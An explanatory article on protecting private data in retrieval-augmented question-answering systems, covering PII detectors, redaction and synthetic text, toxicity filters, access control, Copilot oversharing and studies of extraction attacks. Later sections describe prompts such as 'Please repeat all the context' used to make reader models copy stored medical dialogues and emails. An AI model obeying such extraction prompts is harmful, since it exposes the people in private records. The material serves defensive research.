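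*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether tools can find clues that reveal a private fact only in combination. In one example, a guest asks a landlord for a fridge that stays cold, carbohydrate counts on the menu and a juice box by the bed. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest diabetes. Presidio and the Privacy Filter scored zero, since neither checks for such combinations. The best model given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 74% precision and 77% recall, with part credit for incomplete groups of clues. People working unaided had 17% recall, so a final read by a staff member offers weak protection against such disclosures. A model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, reached about 80% precision and recall after training on the benchmark's own examples.

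Cleaning a corpus is harder than this test. *QuasiLeak-Bench* gives the detector the writer's true profile and a list of which facts to hide, but an operator with a million old documents has neither. The test also confines each set of clues to one message, whereas a retriever can show the reader passages from five documents at once. Someone who can't be identified from any one of those passages may be identifiable from all five together.

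Older detectors for medical text show a similar weakness. In *Beyond De-Identification* (2025), a trained model found 97% of time expressions and 96% of family details, but only 23% of phrases about circumstances. The test set had only 30 phrases of that last type.

Full recall may not exist for indirect clues. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) points out that whether a detail identifies someone depends on what the attacker already knows. For example, a neighbour could identify the person from the sentence about the children's section, but a stranger probably could not.

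### What a detector with 95% recall leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, of which 10,000 contain personal data, and a detector finds 95% of those. It misses 500. If the system drew its five passages at random, the chance of including at least one of the 500 would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{500}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^5\approx 0.0025$$

or about 0.25%, one question in 400. An operator might reasonably accept that.

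But retrievers choose passages that match the question, rather than at random. If one of the missed passages gives a former patient's name and diagnosis, it will closely match a question containing that name and will be in the top five almost every time. The cleaning can make this more likely, because the filter has masked the patient's name in every other passage, so fewer passages match the question as well.

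The 0.25% therefore doesn't match the risk that almost any individual faces. People whose passages the filter caught face a much lower risk from those passages, while those in the missed 500 are almost certain to be exposed once somebody asks about them by name. The most likely to ask are people who already know them, such as a relative or an employer. The number of exposures depends on how many questions name these people, which the detector's recall does not measure.

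Detectors will also miss some people's data more often than others'. A detector that fails on an unusual surname will probably fail on it throughout the corpus, leaving one person exposed in dozens of passages. In a smaller comparison by Krčo and colleagues, attackers re-identified 48% of people from English text that Presidio had cleaned, 88% from Spanish and 86% from Chinese. A tool with a good average score may therefore give immigrants in an English-speaking town the least protection.

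False alarms also add up. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 clean passages, it damages 9,900 of them, slightly more than the 9,500 passages it correctly cleans. This is why Hsu and Berlin set their detector's threshold based on its false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, most of which contain nothing to detect.

An organisation usually has a list of its staff, patients or clients, so it can search the cleaned corpus for each name and number on the list and fix any passage where one remains. Burkin's toolkit includes such a check and blocks the release of text that still contains a known identifier, though the study's data had no matching records to test it on. The search won't find nicknames or misspellings, but it targets the passages that a question containing someone's name would retrieve.

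### What to put in place of the removed text

After finding a name or number, the software can delete it, mask it, replace it with a fake one or rewrite the sentence. In the library's heating guide, the choices might look like this.

| Treatment | Text that enters the index |
|---|---|
| None | Ring Maria Voss on 07700 900142 if the boiler fails. |
| Deletion | Ring if the boiler fails. |
| Masking | Ring NAME on PHONE if the boiler fails. |
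| Consistent pseudonym | Ring Helen Marsh on 07700 900318 if the boiler fails. |
| Rewriting | Ring the duty caretaker if the boiler fails. |

Deleting text can leave sentences that look complete but lack their main information. A mask at least shows the reader model that something is missing, so the answer can note the gap. But if the same mask replaces every name, nobody can tell whether the person who reported a fault also repaired it.

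Consistent pseudonyms give each person the same fake name throughout the corpus, which preserves the connections between passages about that person. They also make it harder to spot a real name that the detector missed, because the names around it are fake. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting* notes that Presidio's built-in replacements do not include consistent pseudonyms, so the operator has to add them.

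Pseudonyms are risky in question answering because the system will repeat them as facts. A resident who asks whom to call about a broken boiler would get a fake name and number, and would ring whoever has that number. *SurrogateShield* (2026) avoids this by restoring the real values before the user sees the answer. In its test of 1,124 queries, none of the labelled personal data reached the outside model, and no fakes remained in the displayed answers. This hides personal data from the company that runs the model, but not from the person asking. Pseudonyms also leave details about the same person linked, which can help identify them, and under European law the resulting text still counts as personal data.

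Rewriting can deal with clues that have no single word to mask, but it depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. Krčo and colleagues tested a method in which one model rewrites a text until another can no longer guess the person's details. When the method used the exact list of details to hide, attackers succeeded on 2% of texts with identifiers in standard form. When it used Presidio's general-purpose list, they succeeded on 56%.

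Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, used a pair of models to criticise and edit answers that contained sensitive inferences, damaging claims about people or dangerous falsehoods. The share of answers with such content fell from 78% to 51%, and usefulness fell from 6.0 to 5.5 out of 10. A safety instruction alone had brought the share down to 55%, so the editing contributed little. Smaller models tended to cut text where GPT-5 rewrote it. The study tested this editing on answers, not on stored documents before indexing.

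### When the answer needs the removed detail

A resident who asks whom to ring on a freezing Sunday needs a name and a number. With a masked corpus, the best possible answer is to ring the duty caretaker, with a note that the number is unavailable. A worse reader model might give a number from its training data or make one up.

Redaction also affects which passages the system finds. The embedding of a masked passage no longer reflects the name, so a question about Maria Voss may miss the heating guide. With pseudonyms, the software would have to replace the name in the question with its pseudonym before searching, which requires keeping the list that links real names to fake ones. If the filter masks all dates, the system can't determine which of two notices is newer or how long a patient waited between appointments. According to *SurrogateShield*, Presidio treats every date as a possible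 birth date, so its precision on birth dates was about 51%.

Precision and recall don't measure these losses because they are based on counts of flagged words, not on whether the system can still answer questions. An operator can check for the losses by comparing the system's answers to 50 real user questions before and after cleaning.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* indexes the original text and uses a pattern-based script to hide personal data only when the server prepares the results. This leaves more options than redacting before indexing. Coloured labels replace the hidden parts, so a researcher can see that a page held an email address without seeing the address. Ordinary searches return snippets of at most 128 words, which makes it impractical to rebuild the corpus from them. Users can flag a result that infringes somebody's privacy, and people can search for their own details as a first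 step towards having them removed. The developers acknowledge that the script may miss some data.

A question-answering system could do the same by redacting passages between the retriever and the reader. The operator could then improve the detector without rebuilding the index, and searches by name would still work. But the private text would stay on the server, where a mistake or a break-in could expose it. Searches would also run against the original text, so a result for a phone number would confirm that the number is in the corpus. Short snippets do little to protect private information, since a diagnosis fits easily in 128 words.

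### Replacing the corpus with synthetic text

An operator can have a language model write substitutes for documents instead of cleaning them. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed SAGE, a two-stage method for doing this, in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*.

A model first identifies the important attributes from a few examples. For conversations between patients and doctors, these included symptoms, medical history, diagnosis and treatment. Another model extracts that information from each conversation, and a third writes a new conversation from the extracted points alone. In the second stage, a privacy agent compares the new text with the original and lists anything that might identify someone. A rewriting agent then revises the text, and these two steps repeat until the privacy agent labels it safe. The process cost about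 $0.003 per document, or roughly $3,200 per million documents.

For each question, the system still finds the relevant original document but gives the reader model a synthetic version of it. Zeng and colleagues attacked the system with 250 prompts that combined a topic with an instruction such as "Please repeat all the context". They used two corpora: medical conversations, and encyclopaedia text into which they had inserted personal details from emails of the energy company Enron. The leak counts below are for GPT-3.5 as the reader. The quality scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, and are for answers written by a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

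| Text given to the reader | Personal details leaked, encyclopaedia | Cases leaked, medical | Answer score, encyclopaedia | Answer score, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | – | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Original | 167 | 75 | 0.032 | 0.085 |
| Simple paraphrase | 28 | 42 | 0.027 | 0.105 |
| SAGE, first stage | 3 | 12 | 0.026 | 0.114 |
| SAGE, both stages | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.113 |

The encyclopaedia score is for Natural Questions. Of the other three question sets, the synthetic text scored higher than the original on one and lower on two. The medical score is hard to interpret, because even retrieving the original conversations barely improved the score over no retrieval. The higher score for synthetic text may mean only that its wording was closer to the reference answers.

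The privacy figures are impressive but come from fairly easy tests. In the encyclopaedia corpus, the phone numbers and addresses were unrelated to the surrounding articles, so any summary would tend to drop them. In the medical corpus, text counted as a leak only if it copied at least ten consecutive tokens from the original. A synthetic conversation that restated a patient's age, rare illness and operation in new words would not count as a leak, even though a neighbour could still recognise the patient.

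Zeng and colleagues describe one such case. The original text mentioned a 25-year-old woman, married for five years, whose right fallopian tube had been removed after an ectopic pregnancy. The first stage dropped the marriage but kept her age, and the second made the identifying details less specific. The researchers also compared 100 synthetic texts with their sources, since an attacker can extract only what the synthetic text contains. One medical text still counted as a leak under the same measure of copied or closely similar wording.

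Useful synthetic text has to preserve facts, and in an unusual case the facts identify the person. SAGE relies on a language model to judge how much detail to keep, and *QuasiLeak-Bench* found that even a strong model misses some revealing combinations of details. Unlike differential privacy, SAGE offers no formal guarantee. It also sent the original texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which many hospitals could not do. When Zeng and colleagues used Llama 3 for parts of the first stage instead, the answers were worse than with no retrieval, although local models have improved considerably since 2024.

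Synthetic text makes the most sense when people ask about general patterns, such as which treatments doctors tend to suggest for a symptom. It is a poor fit for the library because users there want to know the actual opening hours and who the caretaker is.

### Toxicity filters and whose text they remove

The two main filters for toxic text are word lists, which reject any document that contains a banned word, and classifiers, which score each passage and reject those above a threshold the operator picks. Classifiers can take context into account, but in the RETRO experiment, choosing the lowest-scoring passages made little difference to how toxic the output was.

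C4 is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train language models. Its makers removed every page containing a word from a public list, originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In the best-known audit of such a list, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter and examined the pages it had removed.

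When 100,000 of the rejected pages were sorted into 50 groups by topic, only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among pages that mentioned an identity, those mentioning sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In small samples checked by hand, 22% of the rejected pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

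Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These rates may somewhat overstate the difference, because the dialect model relies on vocabulary and may be more likely to assign a page full of banned slang to one of the first two groups. Still, the gap is very wide, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

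The rule also removed long pages more often than short ones, because a single banned word was enough to reject a whole page. By their counts, the list removed about 30 million pages with 42 billion tokens, or 1,400 tokens per page, while the pages that survived averaged about 430. A long medical article, for example, has more chances to include a banned word. An operator who splits documents into passages before filtering would lose much less text.

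This evidence is from 2021 and about a word list, so it does not show how current classifiers treat the same dialects. A classifier trained on people's judgements of offensiveness could repeat their mistakes about unfamiliar dialects. An operator can check for this by comparing how often the classifier rejects harmless passages from different groups of writers.

A word list would remove the abusive forum post from the library's corpus. It would also remove a student's reply that quoted the abuse to object to it, but would keep a polite post saying that the class attracts the wrong sort of person. The library could instead store a toxicity score with each passage and leave the text in place. The system would then skip high-scoring passages when answering public questions, but a moderator looking for abuse to report could still retrieve them.

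## Controlling which passages each user can retrieve

The library can use a toxicity score to treat a moderator and a member of the public differently, and the same approach works for private text. If each passage has a record of who may read it, the staff phone list can stay in the corpus unredacted for the people who need it. Most organisations already keep such records as access lists, which name the people and groups who may open each document. The file system checks the list whenever somebody tries to open the document.

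An ordinary retriever does not check whether the user is allowed to see a passage. *Securing the Agent* (2026) points out that when several client firms share one system, a question from one firm can retrieve another's confidential file because that file scores highest.

### Copying permissions into the index

A permission-aware system copies each document's access list to every passage cut from it, then checks those lists against the identity of whoever asks a question. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes how one commercial search service does this. The service can read access lists automatically from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product. For many other file stores, the builder has to supply each document's list along with its text. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) recommends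 recording people and groups by their permanent ID codes, which stay the same when a name changes. If a passage arrives without a list, the safest rule is to hide it from everyone until someone provides one.

An access list that covers a whole document can be too coarse. If the library's handbook contains both the heating guide and the phone list, anyone who may open the handbook can retrieve both. The library would have to split the file or give some passages their own access lists.

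When a question arrives, the system has to establish who is asking. Microsoft describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the application sends the search service a string that identifies the user or group, and the service returns only passages with a matching string. This works with any version of the service, but a bug in the application could send the head librarian's string with a volunteer's question, and the service would not detect the error. In the second, the service checks a token, a credential that the sign-in system issues to the user, which makes that mistake harder to make. If Microsoft's service cannot check permissions, for example because the directory of users is down, it returns an error instead of partly filtered results, so users temporarily lose search but nobody sees a forbidden passage.

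Copied lists also go out of date. According to Microsoft, the service enforces whatever access list the operator last wrote to the index, so a change to the original file's permissions has no effect until the operator updates the copy. With a nightly update, someone who loses access to a file at nine in the morning can still retrieve its passages until that night. Group membership is easier to keep current. If the index stores only "library staff" and the system looks up the user's groups for each question, people who leave the staff lose access as soon as an administrator removes them from the group. An operator who can't update everything at once should process removals first, because exposing passages to someone who has lost access is worse than making a newly authorized user wait.

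Agents that search raw files, such as GrepSeek, have no index to store these lists in. The operator can instead run each search under the user's own account, so the computer's file permissions apply to every command.

### Filtering before and after the search

A builder can remove forbidden passages after the retriever has picked its top-k, or restrict the search to permitted ones from the start. Suppose a user may read 5% of the passages in a corpus, and permitted passages are as likely as any others to match the question. Of the top five, an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 survive a filter applied afterwards. The chance that none survives is

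$$(1-0.05)^5\approx 0.77$$

so about three questions in four reach the reader with no passages at all, even if the corpus holds good ones that the user may read. The builder could fetch more passages to compensate, but would need about 180 to have a 95% chance of keeping five.

Results for real questions will not match these numbers exactly. People mostly ask about their own work, which they have permission to read about, so more passages would often remain after filtering. Fewer would remain when someone asks about a subject that another department restricts to its own staff.

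Filtering inside the search avoids the shortage. If *A(p)* is the set of people who may read passage *p*, the retriever first narrows the corpus *C* to the part that user *u* may read, then ranks only that part:

$$C_u=\{p\in C:\ u\in A(p)\}$$

$$Z_k(q,u)=\underset{Z\subseteq C_u,\ |Z|=k}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{p\in Z}s(q,p)$$

In the library's example with *k* = 2, a volunteer's question about whom to ring about the heating matches the guide and the phone list. A late filter would leave only the guide, while an early one would return the guide and the opening hours, which show when someone will be in the building. However, early filtering can slow retrieval or make it miss good matches when the filter admits few passages, because fast indexes compare a question with only part of the corpus.

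Early filtering is also safer. With a late filter, forbidden text has already left the index, so one faulty line of code can send it to the reader. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites work by Budigi and Sirigiri in which moving the check into the database cut leakage between client organisations from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two leaks, and 1,000 clean queries can't rule out a true leakage rate of up to roughly 0.3%. The better argument for early filtering is that a search can't return a passage that was excluded beforehand.

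This holds only if the access lists are right. Where files have no usable lists, some builders ask a language model to judge whether a person's role entitles them to a document. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for this method on invented roles. The survey also cites a learned filter for confidential projects whose recall fell to 74% when questions did not name the project. Such filters may be useful as a second check, but they are a poor replacement for an exact comparison of identities.

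The check also has to cover everyone who will read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system should use a passage only if every intended recipient may read it. If a group *G* shares a chat, the searchable corpus is the overlap of what its members may read:

$$C_G=\bigcap_{u\in G}C_u$$

Under this rule, having even one volunteer in the library's staff chat would keep the phone list out of every answer there, and staff may find that irritating enough to ask for the rule's removal. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in group channels in the Teams chat program, is less strict. According to Microsoft, it checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel. It warns the person asking that the answer may reveal restricted information to others, and administrators can switch the agent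 off.

### Files that too many people can open

Even exact enforcement fails to protect a secret when the access list includes people who shouldn't see it. The best-known case is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's files, emails and chats. It shows users only what they already have permission to view, but, as Microsoft acknowledges, this may include widely shared files they didn't know about. People upload documents without checking who else can open the folder, and some would rather share with a large group than choose individuals. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a post on Microsoft's blog, lists other causes of oversharing: sites that are open to the whole organisation, sharing settings that default to everyone, and folders whose permissions do not match their site's. These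 are mostly configuration mistakes, and they can go unnoticed for years because nobody checks for them.

On 1 December 2026, a comedy sketch on TikTok made the problem widely known. In it, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked not for sharing and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Brenda is fictional and that the sketch exaggerates by giving Copilot access to every file on the company's site. Copilot could have told her about the restructuring only if she already had permission to open the file.

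Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that the firm had seen many cases in which agents gave employees important information they should not have had. The statement includes no organisation names or counts, so it is evidence that such exposures happen, but not of how often. Zenity also has an interest in the answer, since it raised $125 million in August 2026 to police AI agents inside companies. The sketch's author, Kyler Cheatham, co-founded a firm that advises businesses on technology.

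The available figures come from companies in the same position. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites a finding by the data-security company Concentric AI that organisations using Microsoft 365 had overshared an average of 16% of their business-critical data. That number depends heavily on who decides which data is critical and how many people can read it before it counts as overshared.

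CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed security leaders in 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data. The article later says that 73% of those organisations did so because AI might surface confidential information from inside the organisation. That is about half of the total, so the two-thirds figure seems too high for that fear. The article gives no sample size, and the survey did not count actual exposures.

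Even well-maintained permissions would not stop individually harmless passages from revealing something in combination. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this as a way around document-level permissions. For example, a staff rota and a budget line for temporary cover may each pass the access check but together disclose an illness. Access lists also do not stop someone with legitimate access from extracting as much as possible, so systems need to limit repeated questions too.

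### The February 2026 fault in Copilot Chat

Organisations can also stop Copilot from using certain material that the user is allowed to read. They attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file or email and write a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Early in 2026 this rule failed because a code error let Copilot Chat pick up labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the timeline from Microsoft's service notice. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft acknowledged it on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

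A Microsoft spokesperson said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. That appears to be right, because the users had written the emails themselves. Exposure is usually judged by who received what, so summarising someone's own email for them doesn't count. But the summary can lead to exposure if the user forgets that it came from a confidential message and pastes it into a report.

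The spokesperson also said that Microsoft's data protection policies had "remained intact". This is harder to accept, since the customers' rule was meant to keep labelled emails away from Copilot and failed to. The fault also had few visible signs, which is more worrying. The writer at Office 365 IT Pros, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, learned of it from a reader's comment, although Microsoft's notice listed the writer's own organisation as affected.

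A simple test would have found the fault. After the fix, the writer sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. An administrator could plant a few such emails in different folders and repeat the question every week. The rule has a weakness even when it works as intended, because Copilot's reply confirms to the user that a confidential email about Project Bunny exists.

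### Reviews, labels and exclusions from search

To prevent the situation in the sketch, an organisation can either correct who has access to the material or leave access unchanged and keep the material out of Copilot's answers.

| Remedy | Who can open the file afterwards | What Copilot can still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing permissions | Only people whom the owner keeps on the list | Answer from it for those people |
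| Restricting a site to a named group | Only that group | Answer from it for that group |
| Labelling a file and blocking that label | Everyone who could before | Cite it, without using its text |
| Excluding a site from search | Everyone who could before | Work on it when a user has it open |

Reviewing permissions addresses the source of the problem, but it is slow. Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* describes a report that counts how many people can open each site. The first run takes up to five days, the data can be 48 hours old, and administrators can repeat it only every 30 days. The count also omits people who could gain access through an organisation-wide link but have not yet used it. The report lists these links separately, so an administrator who ranks sites by the main count alone could overlook one that thousands of people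 could open.

Administrators then have to ask the owner of each site to correct it, because Microsoft does not let them see the details of individual files. According to Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports*, a request stays pending until the owner completes it. The reviews do not cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files. An owner who has forgotten why a group has access may also leave that access in place for fear of breaking something. In urgent cases, an administrator can restrict a whole site to a named group, which overrides all existing permissions and will probably lock out some people who need access.

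Labels are more precise but easy to misunderstand. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" while nothing stops Copilot from reading it. The label blocks Copilot only if an administrator has written a Copilot rule that uses the label, or has set the label to encrypt the file without granting the right to copy text. Encryption works in more places than the rule, but it also stops people from copying text they need.

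Even a correct rule has gaps. Microsoft says that it does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or files that users upload into a question, and that changes can take four hours to apply. A label on a SharePoint site does not pass to the files inside it, so labelling only the site does not protect them. Blocked files can still appear among an answer's citations. In the sketch, Brenda would learn a good deal from a title about restructuring even if Copilot never read the file's text.

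The rule also doesn't protect sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to address this in Cowork, Copilot's agent for longer tasks, by excluding files that automatic classification has already identified as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027. Any unlabelled sensitive file that the classifier misses will stay available to Cowork.

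Excluding a whole site from search needs no labels. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery removes a site's files from organisation-wide search and from what Copilot finds through that search. For about its first two years, files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared still came up, but Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would end this exception. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), the change is likely to have little practical effect because it only removes a corner case, and people with permission can still open the files directly.

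According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the exclusion also cannot cover OneDrive, and it can take more than a week to apply to a site with over 500,000 items. Microsoft warns against overusing it, because Copilot's answers become less complete as more sites are excluded. An older control, described in Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, instead limits search to an approved list of sites. Users can still find files they own or have recently opened, but the control also narrows search for employees who don't use Copilot.

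### Whether the permissions or the retrieval system is at fault

Many administrators argue that the retrieval system is not at fault. If Brenda could open the restructuring file, whoever shared it made the mistake, and she could have found it with an ordinary search. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) recalls that Delve, an earlier Microsoft app, was also remarkably good at surfacing sensitive documents, and blames careless permissions in that case too. The administrators are right that the lasting fix is to correct the file's access list, which closes every route to it at once. Hiding the file from Copilot still leaves it open to anyone who browses to the folder.

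But the same history suggests that the objection is not a full defence. The permissions were carelessly set before Delve arrived, and people noticed the files when a new tool began to look for them. Bargury argues that permission systems relied on the effort of searching. A curious employee might have needed days to find the file, and few would have bothered, but an agent can keep searching without tiring. Brenda did not even need to be curious, because she asked for help with her goals and the system did the searching for her. Nissenbaum saw a similar change when court records moved online.

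Microsoft has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation, since it sells both Copilot and tools for cleaning up permissions. Even so, Minasyan writes on the company's blog that Copilot amplifies existing gaps in access. An operator who knows this and still connects the assistant to every file makes a separate decision from the earlier mistakes of the people who shared the files.

The operator can also make this decision gradually. Minasyan suggests starting with a small group of users and up to 100 popular, low-risk sites, then correcting permissions as the system expands. The library could connect the opening hours and the heating guide first, and add the personnel folder only after somebody has checked who can open it.

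## Limiting what repeated questions can draw out of a private corpus

Permissions control which records a person may search, but they don't help when an operator wants everyone to get answers based on private records and nobody to see the records. Suppose a clinic builds a system that uses 200,000 past conversations between patients and doctors to tell patients what has helped others with the same complaint. No patient may read those conversations, so an access list would leave the system with nothing to search. If the system searches them anyway, an answer that copies one exposes the patient who wrote it. A single answer may reveal only a few lines, but the same person can ask hundreds more questions.

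### How much private corpora leaked in tests

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) made the first measurements of this kind, in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, on an older design. A kNN language model stores each stretch of text in its corpus together with the word that followed it. To predict the next word *y* after some text *x*, it finds the *k* stored stretches nearest to *x*, lets the words that followed them vote, and mixes the result with the language model's own prediction:

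$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

The private corpus was about 500,000 Enron emails, and the model was GPT-2 (2019). The researchers tried to recover phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses. They separately tried to reconstruct whole texts. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

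| Language model | Corpus | Perplexity | Identifiers recovered | Texts largely reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained further on the emails | None | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public | Emails | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Trained further on the emails | Emails | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private corpus leaks more than a model trained on the same emails. That holds for identifiers, but the corpus produced slightly fewer reconstructed texts. A safer conclusion may be that the two leaked about equally and that combining them leaked most.

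When the researchers replaced the identifiers in both the corpus and the training text with random public ones, at most one private identifier leaked, and perplexity rose only to 16.38. However, they used pattern matching to find the identifiers to replace and then counted leaks of those same identifiers, so the test couldn't measure leaks of identifiers that the pattern matching missed. Raising *k* also reduced leakage, because no small group of records could dominate the vote. A question-answering system doesn't take such a vote, and its reader receives each passage whole.

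Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who also developed SAGE, tested that more usual design in *The Good and The Bad*. They used one corpus of 200,000 medical dialogues and another of 500,000 Enron emails. Each dialogue or email was one passage, and the retriever returned two passages per question. The readers were GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, all with safety training. Like any user, the researchers could only send questions and read the answers.

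The researchers sent 250 broad requests, meant to draw out any stored text, and 250 targeted requests, which sought either contact details from the emails or dialogues about a particular disease. A request counted as successful if the answer copied at least 20 tokens directly from the corpus. For targeted requests, they also counted the contact details or relevant dialogues they obtained.

| Corpus | Reader | Broad requests that drew out a copy | Targeted requests that drew out a copy | Target items obtained |
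|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 107 | 118 | 89 |
| Medical | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 96 | 54 | 41 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 115 | 183 | 148 |
| Emails | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54 | 46 | 107 |
| Emails | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 95 | 117 | 256 |
| Emails | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 116 | 129 | 205 |

With GPT-3.5, nearly half of the broad requests succeeded on each corpus, and almost three-quarters of the targeted medical requests did. Larger reader models were not consistently safer or riskier. Changing the embedding model or the randomness of the reader model's word choice did not prevent substantial leakage.

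Counting only exact copies understates the problem. GPT-3.5's answers to the broad email requests copied 122 different pieces of text, but 208 closely resembled stored text. Still, a hundred or so dialogues are a tiny part of a corpus of 200,000. The tests show that someone can extract records with little effort, but not how long it would take to copy most of the corpus. Studies presented in 2025 and 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that the problem persists. The more recent is *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*.

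Zeng and colleagues found that retrieval made a language model less likely to reproduce its training data. They tested GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose training data included the Enron emails. Over 5,000 requests without retrieval, it output 245 email addresses, 27 phone numbers and 34 web addresses from that data. With Wikipedia text as the corpus, the counts fell to 2, 2 and 3. Given the opening of 1,000 training texts, the model completed 213 of them without retrieval and 70 with Wikipedia.

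Adding a warning against sensitive content did much less, and the number of email addresses rose slightly, to 252. The researchers suggest that retrieved text makes the model focus less on what it memorised. But when the corpus was another collection of emails, the model output 151 identifiers from that collection and 42 from its training data. Retrieval had partly replaced leaks from the training data with leaks from the corpus, so an operator benefits most if the corpus contains less private information than the training data.

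### Retrieving less, and summarising first

One precaution is to give the reader fewer passages, but this did not consistently reduce leakage in Zeng and colleagues' tests on the emails. With GPT-3.5, broad requests drew out exact copies of 118 pieces of text when the retriever returned one passage, 123 with two and 101 with four. Close resemblances fell from 240 with four passages to 121 with one, but targeted requests drew out more contact details with one passage (200) than with four (147).

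The researchers think the reader models repeated only part of their input because they could not handle long inputs. Current models handle long inputs much better, so the number of passages may matter more now. The study didn't measure whether retrieving fewer passages lowers accuracy, though Lewis and colleagues' results suggest that it can.

Requiring a minimum similarity worked better. This rule drops any top-*k* passage whose embedding is too far from the question's, even if fewer than *k* remain. Zeng and colleagues varied the maximum distance allowed and, on the medical corpus, scored each answer by how much wording it shared with the doctor's actual reply.

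| Greatest distance allowed | Dialogues obtained by targeted requests | Texts copied after broad requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 122 | 121 | 0.391 |
| 1.0 | 118 | 113 | 0.363 |
| 0.8 | 127 | 63 | 0.361 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 5 | 0.370 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 0 | 0.358 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.274 |

At a limit of 0.4, broad requests got nothing and the answer score was only 8% lower than with no limit. Stopping the targeted requests as well required a limit of 0.2, which lowered the score by 30%. That was still far above the 0.100 the reader scored without retrieval. The clinic's real loss might be larger, because the test questions were complete patient messages, which are probably closer to the stored dialogues than the few words most people type into a search box.

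Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, explain why it helps to retrieve only passages that closely match the question. Requests designed to bring up as many different passages as possible tend to be unnatural and match none of them well. This limit is weaker against a prying question that reads like a patient's own, because it will match as closely as the patient's would.

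Zeng and colleagues also had a model cut each passage down to what was relevant to the question before the reader model saw it. With broad medical requests, the number of copied texts fell from 117 to 64 when the summarising model could only extract sentences, and to 51 when it could reword them. Targeted medical requests obtained 41 or 42 dialogues instead of 89. On the emails, targeted requests still obtained 11 or 12 contact details, against 12 without summarising, since a summary written for a question about a phone number will keep the number.

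Summarising lowered the answer score from 0.391 to about 0.129, barely better than with no retrieval. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which rewards an answer for repeating the stock phrases of stored dialogues, and a summary removes those phrases. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that summarising is a safeguard with little effect on accuracy. Reordering the passages to put the most relevant first reduced accuracy only slightly, but it barely reduced leakage.

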